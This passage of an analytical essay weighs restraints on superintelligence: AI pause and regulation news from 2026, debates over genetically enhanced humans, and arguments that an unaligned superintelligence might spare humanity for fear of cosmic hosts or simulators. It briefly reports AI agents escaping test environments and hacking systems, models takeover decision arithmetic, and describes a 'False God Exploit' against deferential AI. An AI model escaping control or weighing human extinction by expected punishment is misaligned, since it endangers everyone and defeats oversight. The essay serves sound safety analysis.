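Developers had taken some smaller steps of their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause shows that a leading company can stop when it is alarmed enough, but it lasted less than two weeks.

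Anthropic has postponed its next large training run until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). To slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

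Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughable. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50, but he now thinks 85 would have been fairer. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks. With the longest legal wait that Amodei proposes, the total would be about a year and a half, which is more useful but still a delay. Investors do not seem to have considered the voluntary version a great sacrifice, as Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

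*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in law: waiting periods, risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five would regulate how companies approach superintelligence without forbidding it. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

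Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow that without an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. A state in the 20% row of the table would reason much like this.

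OpenAI's proposal comes closer to a ban. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, describes a post in which the company's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They want leading developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A low enough limit would prevent superintelligence for as long as it held, but OpenAI expects the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and it needs its competitors to accept them.

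### What governments had agreed to

At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The declaration would rule out a superintelligence that nobody controlled, but would allow one that obeyed its owner. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such calls but wanted a halt to the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement. At the same UN meeting, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

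Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported plans for regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that after meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government promised to stop building anything. The incident channel could still be valuable, because a government that can ask about a strange event in a rival's data centre has less reason to assume the worst.

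The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems.

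These powers cover what companies sell in Europe. The threat of losing that market could make a company more careful, but it might never sell a superintelligence. It could keep the system in its own data centre, outside Europe, and use it to do research or make money. Some lawyers also argue that the EU's law exempts testing done for research. A superintelligence may first become dangerous during that testing.

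## Whether society would permit enhanced humans

Governments have done much more to prevent genetically enhanced humans than superintelligent machines. Many would imprison a doctor who started a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. Worries about the child's health explain much of this. In 2002, three lawyers gave a more drastic reason, which was that altered and unaltered humans would end up killing each other.

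### The case for a treaty

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a worldwide ban on cloning people and on making genetic changes that children would pass on to their own descendants. They thought the danger to the children was reason enough, but they also made an argument about the species:

1. If the law lets people clone or alter embryos, some will try to make "better" children.
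2. If they succeed, a new human species or subspecies will emerge.
3. Its members will probably look down on ordinary humans, who may in turn see them as a threat.
4. One side will enslave or kill the other, or strike first to avoid that fate.
5. Scientists and laboratories can move from country to country, so only an internationally enforceable ban can prevent this.

Annas and colleagues say posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans "may engage in a preemptive strike". They say this "predictable potential for genocide" makes experiments that could create posthumans potential weapons of mass destruction.

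Annas and colleagues took their second premise from the biologist Lee Silver, who expected parents to buy genetic advantages for their children much as they now pay for early education. He thought market demand made this unstoppable and that it would eventually split humanity into the "GenRich" and "the naturals". Annas and colleagues accepted his forecast but thought a treaty could prevent the split. They considered equal access to enhancement a fantasy in a world where, by their figure, fewer than ten per cent of people had modern medical care.

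The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would oblige countries to outlaw any pregnancy begun with a cloned or heritably altered embryo. Countries would also have to oversee fertility clinics, and none could opt out of any part of the treaty. The preamble also expresses concern that others might deny the altered children their rights. Anyone who wanted to alter the species would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

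The argument for a ban is precautionary, so showing that a massacre is unlikely does not defeat it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of genocide might justify giving up a good deal. But the ban would also stop parents from removing a gene that causes a fatal disease. And it would work only if countries complied, while Gregory Stock, a defender of enhancement, argued that every country would have an economic reason to break the treaty and capture the market. If a ban moved the work to one secretive state, it could produce the isolated group of altered people that Annas and colleagues feared.

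### Whether altered humans would become a separate species

Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, uses genetics to test the second premise. Any two people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA, or one in every thousand. A modern human and a Neanderthal differed at about three in every thousand, yet Neanderthals had children with our ancestors. If two in a thousand were enough for a new species, enhanced people would have to differ from everyone else at about 6 million places, which Kornienko thinks enhancement is very unlikely to achieve.

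Species usually separate because two groups stop breeding with each other. This can happen within two generations, as it did with some Galápagos finches after an immigrant's descendants grew unusually large beaks and no longer attracted local mates. Enhanced people might likewise lose interest in unenhanced partners, but Kornienko expects some marriages across the divide unless a totalitarian state prevents them. Engineers could also prevent interbreeding by changing how sperm and egg recognise each other, but few parents would pay for that, because their child could then have children with almost no one.

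Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, thinks a new species is possible. Engineers might add genes from other animals, and changes could accumulate until a human and a posthuman could no longer have viable children. Rueda is writing about the very distant future, while Kornienko asks what would follow from legalizing editing, so both could be right.

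Marriage between enhanced and unaltered people would make the two groups harder to tell apart. Suppose a woman has two altered copies of each of 100 genes, and she and her descendants all marry unaltered people. Her child has one altered copy of each gene, her grandchild has altered copies of about 50, and her great-grandchild about 25, unless someone edits the family's genes again. Parents would also choose different traits, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, so enhanced people would not all share the same set of altered genes.

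### Citizenship without a species test

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) also predicts a continuum of differently enhanced people that overlaps with the unenhanced. But his main reply to Annas and colleagues is that societies have built legal institutions to prevent one group from enslaving another. Societies always run the risk that one group will decide another is fit for slavery. The tallest 90% of the population, for example, could get together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. The institutions that guard against this risk already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence.

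Height is an easy case, since tall people rarely think of themselves as a group and gain little power from being tall. But the example shows that people don't always gang up on a minority just because they can. A continuum also lacks the clear dividing line that worried Katja Grace in the case of machines.

Annas and colleagues also claimed that human rights depend on belonging to the human species. The sociologist James Hughes calls this "human-racism". In *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism* (2004), he bases citizenship on being a person. He follows John Locke in defining a person as a thinking being that can reason and knows itself as the same being over time. Apes, posthumans and machines could all qualify. Many people would reject this test because Hughes concludes that fetuses and the brain-dead are not persons. In an essay on Gizmodo, he compares the feared posthumans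 to illegal immigrants who haven't arrived yet and who, when they do, "will be us and our children".

Hughes's principle sets out what posthumans and humans would owe each other, but it doesn't make either side comply. It also leaves open who decides how much reasoning is enough. If posthumans wrote the test, they might set the standard too high for ordinary humans to meet. Bostrom partly answers this by pointing out that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. That history is encouraging, but in each case the people who already had full status decided whom to admit, and posthumans might one day make that decision about ordinary humans.

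The dispute continued in *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), a set of letters to the *Hastings Center Report* by Hughes, Bostrom and Jonathan Moreno. Hughes and Bostrom replied to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who had reviewed the literature on enhancement. Moreno wrote about research that could help people make weapons.

Hughes appealed to the Enlightenment ideal of solidarity among equal citizens, whatever their biology. But he admitted that some posthumans might choose to remove all their fellow-feeling for unenhanced humans. He thought keeping the capacity for solidarity would limit what people could be free to become. This is a large concession from a defender of enhancement, because somebody would have to enforce the limit.

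Agar agreed that posthumans would have moral status but doubted that this would determine how they behaved. He wrote that a piece of paper with your name on it ought to be enough to protect a pile of money on a street corner, but is no substitute for a bank. Posthumans and humans might treat each other as equals, or they might respond to a difference in power "in the way that people always have".

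Bostrom's letter addressed why people might want to permit posthumans. People already want to avoid cancer and dementia, and they still want to after seventy. He estimated that people would live about a thousand years on average if medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same. Agar replied that it is not irrational to prefer a human life. Both positions are compatible with letting people choose, but one person's choice to become much more powerful also affects other people.

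### Whether difference leads to massacre

Genocide does not require a difference in species, or even in ability. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi, who spoke the same language as the Hutu and had often married into Hutu families. The killers used identity cards to help tell the two groups apart. Mixed families therefore offer weaker protection against such violence than defenders of enhancement suggest.

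This point helps Annas and colleagues in one respect, because it means their argument does not need its second premise. Kornienko acknowledges that people might see the enhanced as a different kind of human whatever geneticists say, as racists have done with other groups. But the same point also weakens the case for a ban, because if political leaders can turn almost any difference into a reason for killing, preventing one more difference removes only a little of the danger.

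Living under one law hasn't always protected people whom others considered less able. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials had judged them "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. That officials could legally do this is a problem for Bostrom's trust in institutions.

Some fears about earlier reproductive technologies did not come true. Charo, in *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, recalls predictions in the 1970s that prenatal testing would increase the stigma of Down's syndrome. Instead, societies largely stopped putting children with the condition in institutions, and the United States passed its main law against disability discrimination in 1990, while genetic screening was spreading. Critics also expected in vitro fertilization to damage the bond between parents and children, but it didn't.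 None of these technologies gave anyone more power, however, so they are better evidence of how societies treat vulnerable people than of how newly powerful people would behave.

Kornienko compares enhanced humans with people who are already exceptional. Academic mathematicians reason far better than most people, and professional basketball players are far taller, yet neither group has started a supremacist movement. But mathematical talent does not bring military power. Hereditary nobles and colonial settlers are closer to what Agar had in mind, and they often used their power to rule others for generations. They usually wanted labour, rent or land, and extermination was the exception, though a terrible one. This history makes oppression by an enhanced elite a serious possibility, especially if only the rich can buy enhancement. It gives much less support to the claim that two groups of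 humans must destroy each other.

### Why enhanced humans would be easier to live with than machines

The number of enhanced people would grow slowly. About 130 million babies are born each year. If parents edited one in a hundred of them from 2030 onwards, the world would have 26 million edited people by 2050, about 0.3% of the population, and the oldest would be twenty. This slow growth would give nobody much reason for a preventive attack, and a government that had misjudged the danger would have decades to change its policy.

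The targets of such an attack would also be children with parents, cousins and classmates. Soldiers have killed children before, but a government that ordered it would have to overcome resistance from families on its own side, and deleting an AI system provokes no comparable resistance. Growing up among ordinary people should also make enhanced humans less willing to harm them, since a child who depends on unenhanced parents has more reason than a machine to care what happens to them.

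However brilliant, an enhanced human would still have only one body and one vote, and would still need to sleep, so the shared vulnerability that Hobbes made the basis of law would remain. Chu (2014) observes in *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?* that almost all law enforcement relies on the fear of death, which beings that replicate easily may not share. Enhanced humans would presumably fear death and prison as much as anyone, and might fear death more if they expected to live for a thousand years.

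Chu expects stronger beings with very different needs from humans, perhaps living in deserts or in space, to leave humans alone. Chu's reason is Gause's law, a principle of ecology that species compete most when they need the same things. This reasoning fits enhanced humans badly, because they would want the same houses, jobs and university places as everyone else. They would be more likely than machines to compete with people for ordinary goods, though they would have more reasons to compete peacefully.

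Legal rights make the biggest difference to whether a society would permit enhanced humans. A government can license an AI system and later order its developer to shut it down, but it can't withdraw permission for a child, who is a legal person from birth. It has to prevent enhancement before the pregnancy, because after that it can only choose how to treat the person. Legal personhood protects enhanced people from the threat of deletion that might drive an AI to attack, but it also prevents a society from permitting a few enhanced people as a trial and then reversing the decision.

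These reassurances are much stronger for the early steps towards posthumans, when people are only somewhat enhanced, than for the most powerful posthumans. Bostrom treats a being that could take over the planet, alone or with a few others, as a separate case. He says its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies.

### The island in *Odd John*

Most of these protections are absent in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John* (1935). John Wainwright is born with an intellect far beyond any ordinary human's. He searches the world for others like himself and founds a secret colony with them on a Pacific island. To get the island, they use hypnosis to make its inhabitants willing to die. When the great powers discover the colony, they send warships, and the colonists finally destroy the island and themselves.

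Both halves of the prediction by Annas and colleagues come true in Stapledon's story. The superhumans treat ordinary people as disposable, and ordinary people move against them. But Stapledon's superhumans appear through random mutation, so no society could prepare for them. They leave their families, live apart and answer to no court. If they had stayed in London and Paris with jobs and relatives, the governments would have had no island to surround and would have known much more about whether these people were dangerous.

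The powers had some reason to fear the colonists, who had killed people. A state could have charged particular colonists with murder and left the rest alone, but it would have needed a trial in which the accused could not control the jurors' minds, which Stapledon's superhumans might have made impossible. The story is a warning about secrecy and separation, and it also shows how superior ability would make ordinary law hard to apply.

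### The law on heritable editing

The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted was never adopted. In 2005, the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The closest thing to their treaty is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which forbids any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. As Charo points out, it forbids this even to prevent a lethal disease. The convention's official commentary mentions the fear that misuse could endanger "the species itself", so the worry about posthumans had some influence on existing law.

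Kornienko describes heritable editing as banned worldwide, which is close to the truth. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant rules in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. The details vary:

| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| China | Prison for serious cases, under a criminal law in force since 2021 |
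| Japan | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, under a law of July 2026 |
| United States | No direct criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used a budget clause to stop the drug regulator from considering applications |
| South Africa | Guidance under review after a dispute over guidelines issued in 2024 |

China tightened its law after the researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Japan's law forbids placing an edited embryo in the womb of a human or an animal, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

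The question is still unsettled in South Africa, for example. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the national ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Participants at a national meeting in October 2026 discussed whether the practice could ever become acceptable, and with what safeguards.

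Many scientists want a pause but not a permanent ban. In 2019, a group that included some of the inventors of gene editing called for a global moratorium, during which countries would agree not to permit edited babies. In 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Their main concern is safety, which will become a weaker reason for prohibition as the technique improves. But a safe technique would attract more parents, and that would strengthen the argument from genocide.

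### What companies and clinics can do

Gene editing of human embryos is improving. To change every cell, editors have to reach an embryo very early, which they can do only through in vitro fertilisation. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that researchers have now edited human embryos at the single-cell stage using base editing, a newer method that changes individual letters of DNA. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) says this method may make it possible to engineer embryos.

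At least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos to prevent disease. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Annas and colleagues had this kind of move in mind when they called for an international ban. Fertility clinics are also much smaller and cheaper than the data centres that train AI models, so a secret one would be harder for inspectors to find. But inspectors would have far longer to look, because an edited embryo takes about twenty years to become an adult.

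Choosing among unedited embryos is already legal in the United States. Companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offer to predict an embryo's future intelligence by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Charo wrote in 2018 that parents used embryo testing almost entirely to avoid serious conditions, and took this as evidence that such fears were exaggerated. That evidence is less reassuring now that companies sell intelligence predictions.

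The effect is small so far. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an IQ about 2.5 points above the couple's average embryo. The expected gain is

gain = *i* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of the group exceeds the average. For ten embryos *i* is about 1.54, so a gain of 2.5 points implies that *s* is about 1.6. The table shows what happens with other numbers of embryos, and with predictions that separate them three times as well.

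| Embryos | Gain with *s* = 1.6 | Gain with *s* = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 12.0 points |

Having ten times as many embryos adds only 1.5 IQ points at current predictive accuracy, and few couples produce even ten that are healthy enough to use. The chosen embryo may also fail to develop. One company, Heliospect Genomics, told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six points, according to undercover recordings that *The Guardian* reported in 2024. Even a gain of that size would be hard to notice, because two people chosen at random differ by about 17 points on average. Better predictions or cheap gene editing could change these figures, but choosing among ten embryos will not produce a posthuman.

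## Restraint for fear of something stronger

Criminal law can deter a fertility doctor because the state is stronger than the doctor. A superintelligence stronger than every state would have nobody on Earth to fear. But it could not be sure that nothing stronger exists elsewhere, and some writers think this doubt gives it a selfish reason to treat weaker beings well.

An early version of the idea is Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating one's inferiors as one would want to be treated by one's superiors. Vinge recalled hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had proposed it. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

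Following the ordinary golden rule can benefit a selfish being because a neighbour can return a favour. Under Good's rule, a being helps the weak, who cannot return the favour, and hopes for kindness from the strong, whom it has not helped. To follow this rule, a selfish being would therefore need some reason to think that its superiors will find out how it treats its inferiors, or that they reason as it does. Vinge hints at the second possibility when he says that if humans could follow the rule, this might show that such kindness is plausible in our universe.

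### A machine that cannot know it is the first

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017) presents a simple version of the selfish argument. Two equally advanced civilisations live a thousand light years apart, and one of them builds a superintelligence. The other may have built its own at any time in the past thousand years, and the news would not have arrived yet. If the older machine is always the stronger, each has about an even chance of being the weaker one. Each therefore has reason to adopt a policy of sparing weaker machines that have the same policy.

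As one commenter pointed out, this works only for a machine that values extra resources less as it gains more. Suppose a machine can either fight for 100 units of resources at even odds or share them and keep 50 for certain. If it values resources by their square root, fighting is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 on average and sharing is worth √50 ≈ 7.1, so it shares. If it values every unit equally, both options are worth 50 on average, and even a slight advantage would lead it to fight.

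This bargain protects other superintelligences but not people. In the story, the older machine therefore demands that the younger one also spare any civilisation that might one day build a superintelligence. It threatens to destroy any machine that would not have spared its own makers. Another commenter replied that a machine considering this threat already exists, and that a rival whose makers died too early will never exist to punish anyone. A selfish machine might then make peace with the superintelligences it meets and conquer every civilisation that has not built one yet. The threat matters only if some existing machine would start a dangerous war over victims it has no other reason to care about.

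A third commenter doubted that the older machine would be much stronger. Once a machine has made the easy improvements to itself, its growth may depend on how fast it can reach new stars, so its location could matter more than its age.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes a more general argument, in a draft that consists mostly of bullet points. By a "cosmic host" he means the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. His argument runs as follows:

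1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may not directly control every region, because some are too far away or because it chooses not to interfere.
3. It may still care about what happens in the regions it does not control.
4. It may be able to influence them indirectly.
5. Its members may share norms.
6. We would have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
7. So we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, which cooperates with others and does not push its own aims too hard.

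The argument first needs stronger beings to exist, and Bostrom gives several reasons to think they do. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. But he thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the part we can observe contains any besides ours. Many of the most likely beings are therefore too far away to punish anyone here, so the argument has to rely on simulators or on influence without contact.

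Norms might form because advanced societies come to share values, or because their members negotiate or predict one another's choices. Bostrom also suggests that most civilisations that fail to align their AI might fail in the same direction, which would leave the universe full of machines that agree with one another. Even two members at war might want an arbiter strong enough to stop them.

Bostrom's moral reasons resemble those of a guest who follows odd house rules, or of a strong passenger in a sleeping compartment who leaves the window open because the others prefer it. He adds that if moral truths exist, minds far beyond ours are more likely to know them. But as Bostrom acknowledges, moral reasons may move only a machine with moral motives; an indifferent machine would need the prudential reasons.

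### Influence without contact

The simplest kind of influence is the prospect of later contact. A superintelligence that spreads through the galaxy may eventually meet an older one, which might be able to work out what happened to the younger one's makers.

Bostrom's other route works without either side sending a signal. Suppose a machine on Earth wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, even in galaxies it will never reach. A distant civilisation that cares about creatures like us works out what kinds of superintelligence tend to arise on planets like ours. It then makes some paperclips for the benefit of the kinds that would spare their makers. The machine on Earth works out that some civilisation probably has this policy, and it spares people to qualify.

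This works only if each side can predict the other. Since simulating each other could go on forever, *Acausal normalcy* suggests that they could write arguments or proofs about each other instead, much like the programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate. But those programs can read each other's code, while a machine on Earth would have to guess what minds exist in places it cannot see.

Under a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere. This turns Vinge's remark about kindness into a reason to be kind. The reason applies only between agents that make decisions in similar ways, and a paperclip maker may have little in common with the agents it hopes to influence.

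The machine must also care about places it can never reach and give weight to effects that its choice does not cause. A machine that considers only the consequences of its actions would ignore a civilisation it can never affect. But if that machine might be in a simulation, its conduct could cause its own reward or punishment, so a commenter on *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* thinks that even it could make this kind of trade.

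### What a small chance of punishment is worth

Sparing people might cost a superintelligence only about a billionth of everything it could have. Let *c* be that fraction, *q* the probability that a stronger being will punish it for killing them, and *L* the fraction of everything that it would then lose. Restraint pays when

*q* × *L* > *c*

If the punishment would take half of everything, the machine should spare people once it thinks the chance of punishment is above two in a billion. *Alignment by default* applies this reasoning to simulations. Even a very small chance that the machine is in one could make sparing people worthwhile, because doing so takes so few resources.

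But a stronger being might want the opposite. Let *r* be the probability that it will punish the machine just as severely for sparing people. The condition becomes

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

With *L* at one half and *c* at a billionth, the results are:

| Chance of punishment for killing | Chance of punishment for sparing | Net gain from sparing, in billionths of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 499 |
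| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | −1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | −501 |

In the last two rows, a machine that acts on every small gain kills everyone. The decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody knows how to estimate either. For example, a simulator might be looking for the most ruthless AI to use in a game or a war, or an older superintelligence might want young civilisations dead before they can build a rival to it.

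There is some reason to think punishment for killing is more likely. Many superintelligences presumably had weaker makers, and those still loyal to their makers might dislike machines that kill their own. A machine that destroys whatever is in its way would also look dangerous to everyone else. These reasons are weak, but when restraint requires so little sacrifice, even a slight difference between the probabilities is enough to favor it.

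Restraint may require a large sacrifice if the stronger being demands more than human survival. In Alexander's story, the younger machine promises to leave untouched every star system that has, or could develop, a sentient species. If keeping this promise meant giving up half of everything, even the certainty of losing half as punishment would only make breaking it equally bad. Fear of something stronger is therefore a much better reason to spare people than to give up most of a galaxy.

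### Whether the machine might be in a simulation

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the simulation argument to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In a typical version, civilisations that keep control of their AI later simulate machines that believe they have just seized power, and reward the ones that spare their makers. Suppose half of all civilisations lose control, and each of the others runs two such simulations. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a machine that cannot tell the difference should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds.

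Soares denies that simulation arguments can trick a superintelligence into submission, but Matolcsi disagrees. Much depends on the machine's goals. If its only goal is to make paperclips in the real world, it gains nothing from a reward inside a simulation, so the simulators would have to reward it with real paperclips. They might prefer to use those resources for something else, and nobody alive today can force them to provide the reward.

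The machine might also notice that its world is fake. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that simulators remove evidence of this even from the mathematics and logic available inside the simulation. They would have to control what a superintelligence can discover by pure thought, which seems far harder than simulating a convincing planet.

Miller, Häggström and colleagues wrote *An appeal to AI superintelligence* (2023) as a letter to a superintelligence. They promise to be kind to any superintelligence that respects humanity, if they ever have power over it in a simulation, but admit that they cannot promise this for everyone else. They also suggest that aliens may be watching Earth. Any such aliens evidently do not object to life, since it is still here, but they might object to a machine that replaced it with paperclips. This is a reasonable attempt to show that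 a machine is more likely to be punished for destroying life than for preserving it. But any aliens watching 66 million years ago did not stop an asteroid from wiping out most species, so they may be indifferent to life or reluctant to intervene.

One reader worried that such appeals might lead a machine to keep people alive without giving them lives worth living. To address this, *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message asking aliens to favour any AI that has treated its creators well. The message would help only if friendly aliens received it.

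### Unknown norms and hostile hosts

A machine cannot follow norms it does not know. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering them, but reasoning alone may not reveal whether anyone else exists, let alone what they want. He also suggests keeping options open until the machine knows more. That is a good reason not to exterminate anyone, whatever the norms turn out to be, because a machine that waits can still change its mind. But it also makes the restraint temporary, since a machine that had explored its whole galaxy and found nobody would have less to fear than when it started.

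Norms would also be hard to enforce across a galaxy. A signal takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so punishing a breach could take longer than recorded history. Other advanced civilisations might not care what happens outside their own territory.

Conflict among the hosts would make matters worse, because an act that pleases one might provoke another. Bostrom thinks a good cosmic citizen could help end such conflicts, as neutral countries sometimes do by providing humanitarian aid or proposing settlements. He adds that clumsy meddling could draw the citizen into the conflict.

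The hosts might also be predators. In a 2026 test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro objected that an AI trained to expect a friendly universe might announce itself in a universe where civilisations survive by hiding. Gemini also described a "False God Exploit", in which somebody exploits a machine's deference to a cosmic authority. For example, a rival could fake evidence of an angry host and give the machine orders in the host's name.

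Deference to a real host could also endanger people. Bostrom thinks it may be wrong to care only about humans and other creatures on Earth. A machine acting as his good citizen might conclude that cosmic norms require it to sacrifice them, and fear of punishment would then give it a reason to do so.

### What language models do with the argument

Gemini's objections come from a test in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), by a researcher who writes as ukc10014. The researcher gave models 30 invented moral dilemmas in which they had to prioritize human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the norms of a cosmic host. The models answered first with no special instructions, then again after reading a "constitution" that put the probability that such a host exists at about 90%.

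Without the constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 0–11% for OpenAI's. With it, Gemini's rate rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by only 3. Gemini's rate rose more, by 25 points, with a version that omitted aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to choose policies that similar agents could all adopt. This suggests that the advice affected Gemini more than the aliens and simulations did. But that version also left out a rule giving priority to preventing severe suffering, and that rule had sometimes steered models away from the host's norms.

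The researcher also had two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debate Bostrom's paper and told one to be more sympathetic to the paper. That copy had largely given in to the critic by about the 24th turn.

Most of these results come from three runs per model. Other language models wrote the dilemmas, often drawing on science fiction, and the researcher could not tell whether the tested models were reasoning or matching patterns. The tests also measured how willing the models were to defer to a host when a document recommended it. None of the models had anything to lose, so the tests do not show whether a powerful machine would hold back out of fear.

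### Whether a host would want superintelligence to exist

Bostrom also applies his argument to whether humans should permit superintelligence. A host that cannot reach Earth has little influence over people, because they don't know its norms and have little power to act on them. A superintelligence might have both the knowledge and the power, so the host may want humans to build one and may dislike delays that raise the chance they never do.

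Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and its competitors will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, governments impose a worldwide moratorium. He thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because public opposition may harden and the agencies that enforce it may gain influence. If he is right about what the host wants, the risk of permanence counts against the treaties that would stop superintelligence.

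However, Bostrom does not think the host would welcome every superintelligence. The host might prefer no superintelligence to a quarrelsome one, and might accept a delay that made the machine more cooperative if there was little risk that the delay would stop it from ever being built. He suggests that a machine content with modest resources could be easier to build than one fully aligned with human wishes, and could suit the host well enough. But a host that feared new rivals might prefer that humans never build a superintelligence, and would then have reason to favour a permanent ban.
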